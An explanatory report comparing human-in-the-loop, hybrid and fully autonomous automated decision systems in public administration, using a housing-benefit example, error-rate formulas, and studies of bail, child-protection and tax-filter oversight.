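# Human-in-the-loop, hybrid and fully autonomous decision systems in public administration

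## What the three oversight structures are

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about individual people, such as whether a family gets a benefit, how much tax a worker owes or whether a driver must pay a fine. It is decades old and already the norm in some agencies. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers in the Netherlands decided 77% of child-benefit cases in 2014 and, around the same time, about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year.

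An agency can oversee decision-making software, whether simple or complex, in broadly three ways. In a human-in-the-loop structure, no decision takes effect until an official approves it. In a hybrid structure, the software decides some cases alone, and officials decide, check or can stop the others. In a fully autonomous structure, decisions take effect without an official acting on the individual case; many laws use the phrase "solely automated" for roughly this.

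### One claim, from application to appeal

Housing benefit, a payment towards the rent of tenants on low incomes, is a convenient example because its rules are mostly arithmetic but the facts can be hard to establish. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a month. A tenant applies online and states the rent, the household and the earnings. The agency establishes the facts by comparing the form with tax data and the population register and asking about any mismatches. It then applies the rules to calculate an amount from income, rent and household size. Finally, it decides the claim and sends a notice with the amount and the reasons. A tenant who disagrees can appeal.

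| Step | Human-in-the-loop | Hybrid | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Tenant enters the data | Tenant enters the data | Tenant enters the data |
| Fact-finding | Machine gathers records; official can ask for more | Machine gathers records; official takes over where they are missing or conflict | Machine gathers records |
| Application of the rules | Machine proposes an amount | Machine calculates; official works out the harder claims | Machine calculates |
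| Decision | Official approves or changes every claim | Machine decides some claims, official the rest | Machine decides every claim |
| Notice | Goes out after approval | Goes out at once, or after the official's decision | Goes out at once |
| Appeal | Official reconsiders the claim | Official reconsiders, sometimes as the first person to see the claim | Official reconsiders, as the first person to see the claim |

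The decision row determines which structure a system has. Staff can work on a file without being in the loop, as they did at the Dutch student-grant agency after 1986. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes clerks there who typed students' paper forms into a computer, which then decided on the application and printed the decision. An official assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection, so the structure was fully autonomous. A few years earlier, officials at the same organisation still had to accept each decision the computer proposed, which in practice meant pressing a button. That was human-in-the-loop by the definition above, which requires an official's approval but not careful review.

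In a hybrid structure, a rule sends each claim either to the machine or to an official. This rule is called the routing, and the share of cases that the machine decides alone is the coverage. Dutch child benefit had a coverage of 77% in 2014. According to Zouridis and colleagues, officials handled the rest because the system had flagged the case as a possible fraud risk, or because the case had an international side (such as a child born abroad) and the databases did not hold enough information. Programmers could in principle have automated some of these cases, but putting a valid reading of the law into code was too complicated or too expensive.

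An override occurs when an official departs from the machine's output. It can correct an error or introduce one.

### On the loop and over the loop

Writers on oversight also describe officials as "on" or "over" the loop. An official on the loop monitors the machine and can stop it. In a paper on aviation, MITRE, an American research organisation, distinguishes a mode in which the system acts once the human agrees from the next mode, in which it acts unless the human vetoes it. If the example agency's officials all went home early, claims that need their agreement would pile up, while claims they can only veto would go ahead.

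If the agency holds every machine decision for two days and an official can pull any claim off the list during that time, the structure is hybrid, since officials can stop individual cases but most go through without human action. The structure is fully autonomous with an off switch if the official sees only a dashboard and can only shut down the whole program, because no official acts on individual claims. The phrase "on the loop" covers both arrangements, which is a good reason to ask what the monitor can stop and by when.

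The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter on research needs in human factors, describes automated workplaces that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The remark concerns operators of technical systems in general, but an official who monitors ten thousand claims, most of them correct, is in much the same position.

"Over the loop" is a looser term. It usually means that officials set the rules, such as income limits and how claims are routed, and review the totals, such as how many claims the machine refused each month. Somebody does this under all three structures. If officials do nothing else, the structure is fully autonomous.

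Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts now hold the discretion that caseworkers used to have, because they choose how to define a statute's vague terms and how to turn the statute into decision trees. Their example is the travel-expense scheme in the Dutch student-finance law. The designers built one interpretation of the scheme into the system's algorithm, and the administrative court later rejected it. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every claimant to whom the rule applies, not just the files one caseworker handles.

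### Where the categories come from

The idea of grading automation by how much the human does comes from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. At one end, a person does everything; at the other, the computer acts on its own, regardless of the person. The levels between differ in how much the computer proposes, whether it needs consent before acting, and what it reports to the operator afterwards.

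Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, selection of a decision, and implementation of the action. A designer can automate each function to a low or a high degree, so the split can describe a system that automates one part of a job heavily and another hardly at all, which a single ladder cannot. For a benefit claim, the example agency could let software fetch the tax data, work out the household's income and pay the money, but still require an official to approve the award. Three of the four functions would then be close to full automation, and the structure would still be human-in-the-loop. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can require the operator to do new coordination work.

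Bovens and Zouridis described a similar progression in public administration, using two Dutch histories. They start from the street-level bureaucracy, political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for agencies whose front-line staff deal with citizens directly and have real discretion. Dutch student grants were once handled this way. Officials knew many of the students, estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and could award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating each step forced the agency to standardise the one before it, and by 1986 it had become what they call a screen-level bureaucracy, where staff work through fixed electronic forms.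 After a reorganisation that began around 1996, applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the agency moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, whose core staff build and maintain the system and handle no individual cases.

The first of these moves happened in a single step for speeding fines. Until 1990, a police officer, a public prosecutor and a judge might each weigh the circumstances of an offence. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency's computer generates the fine. An official assesses the case only if the driver appeals. The change removed the influence of the officer's mood, but also some legitimate considerations. For example, a prosecutor could previously reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this.

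The three oversight structures correspond poorly to Bovens and Zouridis's three types, which they summarise as having full, partial and no human involvement in individual cases. Their types describe what an organisation's staff mostly do, while the oversight structures depend only on whether an official acts on the decision before it takes effect. For example, Bovens and Zouridis class the student-grant agency of 1986 as screen-level, with partial human involvement, because clerks still handled the forms, although nobody approved the decisions.

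Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, objects to fixed categories like these. Engin argues that authority passes gradually from people to software, as when credit programs go from advising a lender's staff to deciding standard applications alone, and that a fixed label doesn't reflect this change. An official may keep the formal power to decide but still depend on an analysis that nobody in the office can inspect. Software also changes after approval, through updates and further training, so the label may no longer fit the system. Engin instead proposes three continuous scales: decision authority, process autonomy, and how accountability is divided between people and software. Thresholds on these scales mark where a different kind of oversight is needed.

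The objection is strongest against the hybrid category. An agency with a coverage of 5% and one with a coverage of 95% are both hybrid, and an agency can move from one to the other just by changing its routing rule. Dutch business taxation seems to be moving toward higher coverage. Officials still assess small and medium-sized firms, but an algorithm picks which of those cases they get, and Zouridis and colleagues report that the automated share is growing.

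The objection is weaker against the other two categories, because an appeal body can establish whether an official approved a given claim before the notice went out. Engin concedes that categories make implementation clearer, and setting thresholds on a scale also creates categories. Engin also lists as limitations that the scales lack validated measures so far and that nobody has tested the framework over time on real deployments. It therefore seems reasonable to keep the three names, but to distrust "hybrid" when it is used without a coverage figure.

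### What kind of software is inside

None of the three structures implies a particular technology, and even a fully autonomous system can be quite low-tech. The oldest kind of system is the fixed-rule program, in which a programmer has written the law as conditions and formulas. For example, if a household has two children and earns less than a certain sum, the program pays a set amount. This works well for statutes that already have an if/then form, but poorly for those that only list interests for an official to weigh. The Dutch child-benefit and income-tax systems are fixed-rule programs. Zouridis and colleagues liken them to Norway's fully automated housing aid, which the legal scholar Jon Bing called a trivial type of legal decision and a system that nobody would describe as artificial intelligence.

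A statistical score, by contrast, comes from a program that compares the claim with past cases and estimates how likely something is, for instance that the stated income is wrong. There is no written rule for why a particular claim scores 0.8. Agencies can use the same score in three very different ways: to advise an official, to route claims, or to trigger a refusal directly. The Dutch tax authority selected returns for manual handling with fraud-risk rules that its staff had defined in advance, and it had announced that data analysis would replace them. Replacing the rules in this way does not change the oversight structure.

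Language-model agents are the newest kind. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An agent is a language model with access to other software, which lets it look up records, keep notes and carry out steps by itself. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. In a housing claim, the model might produce the sentence "income exceeds the limit", and the agent might then decide to refuse the claim and send the letter. An agency can place an official between the output and the decision, or between the decision and the action. Human-in-the-loop oversight requires one before the letter takes effect.

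Real systems mix the three. An agency could use a language model to read the tenancy agreement, a score to select the claims that need human review, and a fixed formula to compute the amount. It makes sense to ask separately what happens when each part is wrong.

### What to compare, and with which numbers

This report compares the structures on five criteria. Speed is measured by latency, the time from application to decision, and capacity by throughput, the number of cases an agency decides in a given period. An agency with a long backlog can have both high throughput and high latency. It may decide 10,000 claims a month while each tenant waits three months. Consistency is the degree to which like cases get like decisions. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, as when a program miscounts the income of every self-employed tenant in the same way.

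Explainability is the degree to which somebody can state and check the actual reasons for a decision. A fluent letter can still give reasons that played no part in the result. Value drift is the gradual divergence of a system's decisions from the values it is meant to apply. If the example agency meant to give tenants the benefit of the doubt, but after five years of small adjustments it refuses doubtful claims, its values have drifted even if no single adjustment looked like a change of policy. Accountability requires an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can judge it and impose consequences.

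Suppose the example agency's machine is wrong on 4% of claims, meaning that its output differs from what the law requires on the true facts. A housing formula usually has a correct answer in this sense, but where a statute calls for weighing interests, people will disagree about which outputs are errors. The 4% includes both overpayments and wrongful refusals, but only those made by the machine. Officials also make errors, at a rate that an agency would have to measure separately.

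With a 4% error rate, a system that processes 10,000 claims a month produces 400 wrong outputs. Under the fully autonomous structure, all 400 become decisions, and only an appeal or a later check can reverse them. Under the human-in-the-loop structure, officials receive the same 400 as proposals, mixed in with 9,600 correct ones. They should override about one proposal in 25, and the number of errors that become decisions depends on how many of the wrong proposals they do override.

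Under a hybrid structure with the Dutch child-benefit coverage of 77%, the machine would decide 7,700 of 10,000 claims alone. If its errors were spread evenly, 308 wrong decisions would go out without an official reviewing them, and the other 92 errors would be among the 2,300 claims that officials handle. Good routing lowers the 308 by sending officials the claims on which the machine is most likely to be wrong. If the routing rule selects claims for reasons unrelated to the machine's errors, the number stays at about 308, and the agency saves labour without directing officials to the mistakes.

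## When an official approves every decision

Officials who review every decision catch some of the machine's mistakes, and the ones they miss would have gone out anyway. But they also introduce errors by changing proposals that were right. The example agency's system makes 9,600 correct proposals a month and 400 wrong ones, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides can cancel most of the benefit of review.

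### The review step

Agencies arrange the review step in very different ways. Two counties in the United States, for example, have used similar child protection software when deciding whether to investigate a family after somebody reports possible abuse or neglect. In both counties, a statistical model scores the risk to the child from 1 to 20, and staff decide.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings. Someone reads out the full account of a call about a child. A team member, usually the supervisor, then looks up a score that predicts how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years. The model relies mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and does not use the new allegation. The team then talks until everyone agrees. Team members do not have to consult the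 score and face no professional consequences for ignoring it.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, departing from the software's recommendation takes more effort than agreeing with it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes call workers who see the score alongside the caller's information and the family's records. If the predicted risk of foster placement is 18 or higher, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave the family uninvestigated. Agreeing requires no approval, which gives a busy worker a reason to agree that is unrelated to the child.

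The wording on an official's screen also affects decisions. Judges who set bail in Kentucky already had a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested, and from June 2011 they also saw a recommendation. Albright found that the recommendations themselves affected bail decisions. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even where the prediction stayed the same. An agency that replaces "income mismatch: high" with "refuse" on its officials' screens should expect different decisions, even though the officials have learned nothing new about the tenant.

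Officials may also have too little time to check each decision properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by a language model, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were small and weren't intended to measure accuracy, but the example agency's officials would face a similar problem. An official who clears 25 housing claims an hour has under two and a half minutes for each, and on average one of the 25 is wrong.

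### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong outputs that officials catch and correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. Two kinds of wrong decision then leave the office. The machine's errors that officials miss make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all decisions, and the errors that officials introduce make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is the sum:

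*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only if officials correct more errors than they create. If the error rate without review is *e*, and officials correct a share *c* of the errors but change a share *f* of the correct decisions to wrong ones, then *ce* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the example agency's officials catch half of the wrong proposals and wrongly override 2% of the correct ones. They correct 200 of the 400 errors but introduce 192 new ones among the 9,600 correct proposals. The agency therefore pays officials to review 10,000 claims a month, and wrong decisions fall by only eight, from 400 to 392.

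Rearranging the condition gives *c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a 4% error rate, the right-hand side is 24, so an official must be more than 24 times as likely to override a wrong proposal as a correct one. The required ratio rises as the machine becomes more accurate. The table keeps the officials' override rates fixed, at *c* = 50% and *f* = 2%, and varies only the machine's error rate.

| Machine's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong after review |
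|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 4% | 400 | 200 | 192 | 392 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |

In the last row, the same officials who helped with a poor machine now more than double the number of wrong decisions. Real officials would probably adapt and override less often as the machine improved. But they might also check less carefully, so that *c* falls along with *f*. If both reach zero, approval changes nothing and the error rate is again *e*.

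The formula gives every error equal weight, although some do much more harm than others. If officials correct wrongful refusals for 200 families but overpay 192 others by a few euros a month, they have done a lot of good, even though the total number of errors has fallen by only eight. Officials can also do a lot of harm while the total hardly changes.

This also means an agency can't judge its review by how often officials override the machine. In the example, they override 392 proposals, or about 4%. If all 392 overrides were corrections, eight wrong decisions would remain, but if all were mistakes, there would be 792. A low override rate can mean either that the machine makes few mistakes or that officials click "approve" without reading.

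### Why rare errors are hard to spot

When errors are rare, even a good warning sign is usually a false alarm. Suppose an odd jump in the stated rent appears in half of the wrong proposals and only 5% of the correct ones. Officials would see it on 200 wrong proposals and 480 correct ones each month, so about seven in ten extra checks would find no error. With a machine that errs on 1% of claims, about nine in ten would find none. Because most of these checks find nothing, officials with a queue to clear will learn to skip them.

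People also come to trust a system after a long run of correct outputs. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, suggest that this is why undue deference to machines is well documented in aviation and healthcare, where people work with reliable automation every day. They expect deference in government to grow if officials repeatedly use systems that perform well. Time pressure and complex tasks may make undue deference worse, according to earlier experiments reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues.

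Some errors don't show up in the records an official checks. If the population register still lists a son who moved out in March, the machine miscounts the household, and an official who checks the proposal against the same register will find nothing wrong. Phoning the tenant might reveal the error, but checking the register more carefully won't. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are and whether the available interventions work, as well as on the overseer's ability. They warn that poor design can make overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

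### Do officials follow the machine too readily?

Automation bias means following a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. It can lead an official to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to disregard a machine's advice, typically after seeing the machine make a mistake. In the formula, automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion raises *f*.

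Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board who had to dismiss one of three teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a human-resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted future performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two always conflicted. The researchers told about half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the score, and the others that consultants had. If people defer to machines in particular, the first group should dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher more often.

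| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. In all three experiments, most people overrode the score whatever its source.

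This is good evidence that people don't automatically obey a computer's output, but it is little evidence of whether officials find errors. Participants saw the conflicting evidence next to the score, in the same table, and made a single decision. An official at the example agency has to notice that something is wrong on one claim in 25, and may need to open another file to see it. People who refused to defer to the score in the experiment could still miss most errors at the agency.

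The second and third experiments also tested for selective adherence, which is following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a common Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. Among the 792 citizens of Dutch descent in the second experiment, 12.3% dismissed the teacher when the name was Moroccan and 8.6% when it was Dutch. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had planned in advance because they predicted the direction. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%, but the experiment was too small to establish that the effect of the name differed between the two groups. The evidence for selective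 adherence to a machine's advice specifically is therefore fairly weak.

Among civil servants the pattern reversed. They dismissed 5.0% of the low-scoring teachers with a Moroccan name and 8.3% of those with a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the Dutch government a month earlier, best explains this. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of fraud risk, and staff had then manually checked the families it flagged, so a case much like the experiment had just been in the news. Civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run through a government-linked panel. The 498 participants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants (6.9% against 8.8%, a difference that could be chance), which gives the scandal explanation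 some support.

Following advice because it fits a stereotype is one example of a wider tendency to follow advice that confirms what people already think. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. If housing officials behave the same way, they will catch some of the system's errors but also overrule it when their own intuition is wrong. Whether their review improves decisions overall depends on how good that intuition is.

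The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether human overseers filter out discrimination. It had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose whom to hire or lend to, with advice from a program that was either discriminatory or deliberately fair. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one, so their oversight didn't stop the program's discrimination from affecting decisions.

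Summaries of this experiment describe the fair program's effect differently. The program reduced gender bias in the professionals' choices, but not nationality bias. On its project page, the European Commission writes more loosely that choices "are still affected by participants' biases". The two descriptions are compatible, because nationality bias survived. EU Policy Lab goes further and suggests that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. That is possible, but the equal rates at which professionals followed the programs' advice show only that they failed to screen out bad advice. It is also hard to see how they could have done so from individual cases, because discrimination becomes visible only when somebody compares many decisions.

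### Whether overrides improve real decisions

Bail is a useful test because American judges often override algorithms and the law gives them a fairly narrow goal. They should release most defendants while limiting the number who miss court or commit another crime before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city served that goal.

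Comparing the judges' results with the algorithm's is difficult for two reasons. First, a strict judge will see less misconduct among defendants than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Second, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges release defendants whom strict judges would detain. The researchers could use the results of those releases to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

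In the study, judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Both the better and the weaker judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, which is another reason not to judge a review by its override rate. The better judges differed in their use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

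A software fault in Allegheny County produced more encouraging evidence. For some time after the county introduced its tool in August 2016, some inputs reached the model incorrectly, often as zeros, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the proper scores and compared them with what staff had done on 11,802 reports. Staff had used more than the displayed score to decide which reports to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only around 30% of the others. The outcomes supported these choices, as the agency went on to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases with an understated score, compared with 15% of the rest in that band.

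Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. A clear difference appeared only among the highest scores, where an override often needed a supervisor's approval. Staff overrode 43% of the "mandatory" labels applied by mistake and 34% of all "mandatory" labels, and investigated the rest. These figures should not go straight into the formula, because the score covers only one aspect of the decision and overriding a correct label may be sensible. Still, the nine-point gap is modest, and 57% of the falsely labelled families were investigated.

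Because the fault was an accident, nobody varied the conditions to find out why staff caught so many of the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to some likely reasons. Staff could hear the call and look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The second reason is worrying in the long run because new recruits will never have worked without a score.

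Colorado provides the strongest evidence that officials can use a machine's advice well, because it comes from a randomized trial. For 17 months from November 2020, the teams could see the score for some randomly chosen families but not for others. Grimon and Mills tracked 4,681 children through hospital records across the state. Children whose families' scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a fall of about 0.03 per child from 0.17 (p = 0.068, meaning a difference this large would appear about seven times in a hundred if the score had no effect). Their combined index of six signs of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

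The teams achieved this by getting better at choosing whom to visit. They did not investigate more families or shift towards the children with the highest scores. From their reading of the discussion notes, Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summed up the family's history and left the team freer to think about what had changed. Notes from meetings with a score mentioned family structure and timing more often. Almost all of the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

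The score also seems to have corrected a bias instead of confirming one. Teams investigated Black children with below-median risk far more often than other children at similar risk when they didn't have the score, and at about the same rate when they did. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but the result is evidence against the pessimistic interpretation of the police experiment.

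However, the trial compared people with a score to people without one, and found that adding a machine to human judgment helped. The case for human approval requires comparing a machine with human review to a machine alone. Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, for legal and practical reasons. They estimate that the teams with a score would have done better than the algorithm by itself. This is plausible, since the algorithm takes no account of the allegation, but the estimate relies on modelling rather than random assignment.

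In bail and child protection, officials added something when they used relevant information that the machine lacked. Housing benefit offers less scope for this. If the official sees the same tax record and register entry as the machine, and these feed a fixed formula, the official can add little and may make an arithmetic mistake. The official is useful for claims where the records are wrong or incomplete and somebody can find out more.

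### Human and machine against the better of the two

Experiments in many other fields support this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 studies and compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved performance where people were better than the AI, but reduced it where the AI was better.

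Most of those systems predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using 420 papers that were almost all new to the analysis, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

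The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when the AI was the stronger party, whereas the 2024 analysis found gains when people were stronger. The results differ because the analyses measured gains against different baselines. A weak chess player with a strong engine plays much better than before, but may still play worse than the engine alone. For an agency that already has a working machine, the relevant comparison is with the machine alone.

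The results behind these averages vary enormously between tasks, and few of the experiments resemble a benefits office. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples by hand. Still, one of its exploratory results was that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when they didn't divide the work, and having an official approve everything the machine proposes is close to not dividing it at all.

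### Ways to strengthen the review

A common proposal is to have officials decide before they see the machine's advice. Suppose officials at the example agency, working out awards alone, are wrong on 5% of claims, and their errors are unrelated to the machine's. They would then be right on 380 of the 400 claims that the machine gets wrong, and wrong on 480 claims that it gets right. The agency would have 860 disagreements to settle, and both the official and the machine would be wrong on only 20 claims.

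This is a big improvement on 392 wrong decisions, provided that somebody settles the disagreements correctly. But officials have to do all the work they did before the agency had a machine, plus some more. It is also optimistic to assume that the errors are unrelated, because a wrong register entry will mislead both the official and the machine. The Colorado teams used a less laborious version, hearing the whole allegation before anybody looked up the score. The trial can't show whether the order made a difference, because every team followed it.

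Seeded errors are deliberately wrong proposals that the agency mixes in with the real ones and removes before any letter goes out. They are mainly useful for measuring how many errors officials catch. If the agency plants 100 in a month and officials catch 50, *c* is about 50%, give or take ten percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because catching an obvious error, such as a rent of €90,000, doesn't show that officials would catch a realistic one. To estimate *f*, the agency would need a second check of proposals that officials changed. The Allegheny fault was in effect a large accidental test of this kind, and it showed that staff noticed understated scores better than overstated ones. It can't show whether planted errors keep people alert, because nobody had told staff to expect any.

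Training might help, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for better guidance on when to override. Before the Colorado trial, staff worked through examples of when not to rely on the score. One was a clear allegation of sexual abuse involving a child with no history, which state law requires the agency to investigate regardless of the score. This training may have contributed to the good result, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider the factors that the best judges use, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail. They haven't tested this, and training may not easily fix the weaker judges' difficulty in telling useful information from noise.

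More time per case should help if officials use it to find information the machine didn't have. The Colorado results fit this, since the gains were concentrated in long discussions. But the teams talked longer about harder cases, and having the score didn't significantly change how long they talked, so the trial doesn't show that extra time causes better decisions. If officials have to approve everything, spending fifteen minutes on each of 10,000 monthly claims takes 2,500 hours a month, most of it on proposals that were already right.

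Closer public scrutiny may also help, since laboratory studies have found less automation bias among people who expect to answer for their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the judges had become more cautious about overriding the algorithm without getting better at judging when to do so.

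## When the machine decides some cases and officials decide the rest

In a hybrid structure, officials can concentrate on the claims on which the machine is unreliable instead of approving every decision. This can produce fewer wrong decisions than the machine alone or a full review, as long as officials decide the claims they get more accurately than the machine would.

### What routing can gain

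Suppose the example agency's machine decides 70% of the 10,000 monthly claims and officials decide the rest. The machine is wrong on 1% of its 7,000 claims, or 70. It would be wrong on 11% of the other 3,000, or 330, so if it decided every claim it would make its usual 400 mistakes. Officials are wrong on 8% of those 3,000, or 240, so dividing the claims this way reduces wrong decisions from 400 to 310.

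In general, let *k* be the coverage, *m* the machine's error rate on the claims it keeps, and *h* the officials' error rate on the claims routed to them. The total error rate is:

*km* + (1 − *k*)*h*

If the machine would have been wrong on a share *r* of the routed claims, routing lowers the error rate by (1 − *k*)(*r* − *h*). In the example, that is 30% of a three-point difference, or 90 fewer wrong decisions a month. Routing reduces errors only if officials make fewer of them than the machine would on the routed claims. If officials always follow the machine's suggestion, *h* equals *r* and the agency again makes 400 wrong decisions. If they are wrong on 12% of the routed claims, the total rises to 430.

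Routing also makes better use of officials who are only moderately good at spotting errors. The officials in the previous section caught half of the wrong proposals and overrode 2% of the correct ones. When they reviewed every proposal, they reduced wrong decisions by only eight. Splitting the same review by type of claim shows why.

| Claims reviewed | Wrong proposals | Errors corrected | Errors added | Effect on wrong decisions |
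|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 that the machine would keep | 70 | 35 | 139 | 104 more |
| 3,000 that it would route | 330 | 165 | 53 | 112 fewer |
| All 10,000 | 400 | 200 | 192 | 8 fewer |

The officials lower the total on the difficult claims but raise it by almost as much on the easy ones. If they review only the difficult claims, the total falls to 288, with less than a third of the reviews. Real officials may override easy proposals less often than difficult ones, which would make full review less harmful than in the table. But selective review works only if the agency can identify the difficult claims. If it picked 3,000 claims at random, the same officials would reduce the total by only two or three.

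### Routing by confidence

An agency can find the difficult claims by using the machine's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose a wrong decision costs the agency €500 on average to put right, and an official's review costs €10. If officials never made mistakes, a review would be worth paying for whenever the machine's chance of error was above 2%. This is an application of Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow derived for machines that read printed characters. Under the rule, the machine decides a case if its chance of error is below a threshold, and otherwise rejects it, meaning that it passes the case on. The threshold depends on the cost of a rejection relative to the cost of an error.

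Officials also make mistakes, and if they are wrong on 8% of routed claims, the threshold should rise to about 10%. Even then, a single threshold can send the wrong claims to officials, because the claims that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for machines. Suppose the machine has a 15% chance of error on a self-employed tenant's claim and an official has a 20% chance. On a claim from a tenant with a lodger, the machine has a 6% chance of error and an official, who can phone and ask, has a 1% chance. A 10% threshold sends the first claim to the official and leaves the second with the machine, so each goes to whichever is more likely to get it wrong.

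"Learning to defer" is a method of training software to avoid this. The software learns from past cases that include the machine's output, the official's decision and the correct answer. It then sends each new case to the machine or the official, depending on which is more likely to get it right. Correct answers are hard for an agency to get, since a file normally records only what somebody decided. The agency would also have to retrain the software when experienced staff leave, because it was trained on the decisions of the officials who worked there before.

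Many public systems are fixed-rule programs that don't produce a probability of error, so their agencies use warning signs instead. In Germany, a filter checks income tax returns for signs that the state might lose revenue, such as a type of income or expense that the taxpayer has never declared before, or a large change from the previous year. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state audit office Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, describes the process. If the filter finds nothing, the computer can issue the tax assessment without any official knowing what the return contains. If it finds something, it produces notes on what to look at, and officials are generally supposed to work through only those notes.

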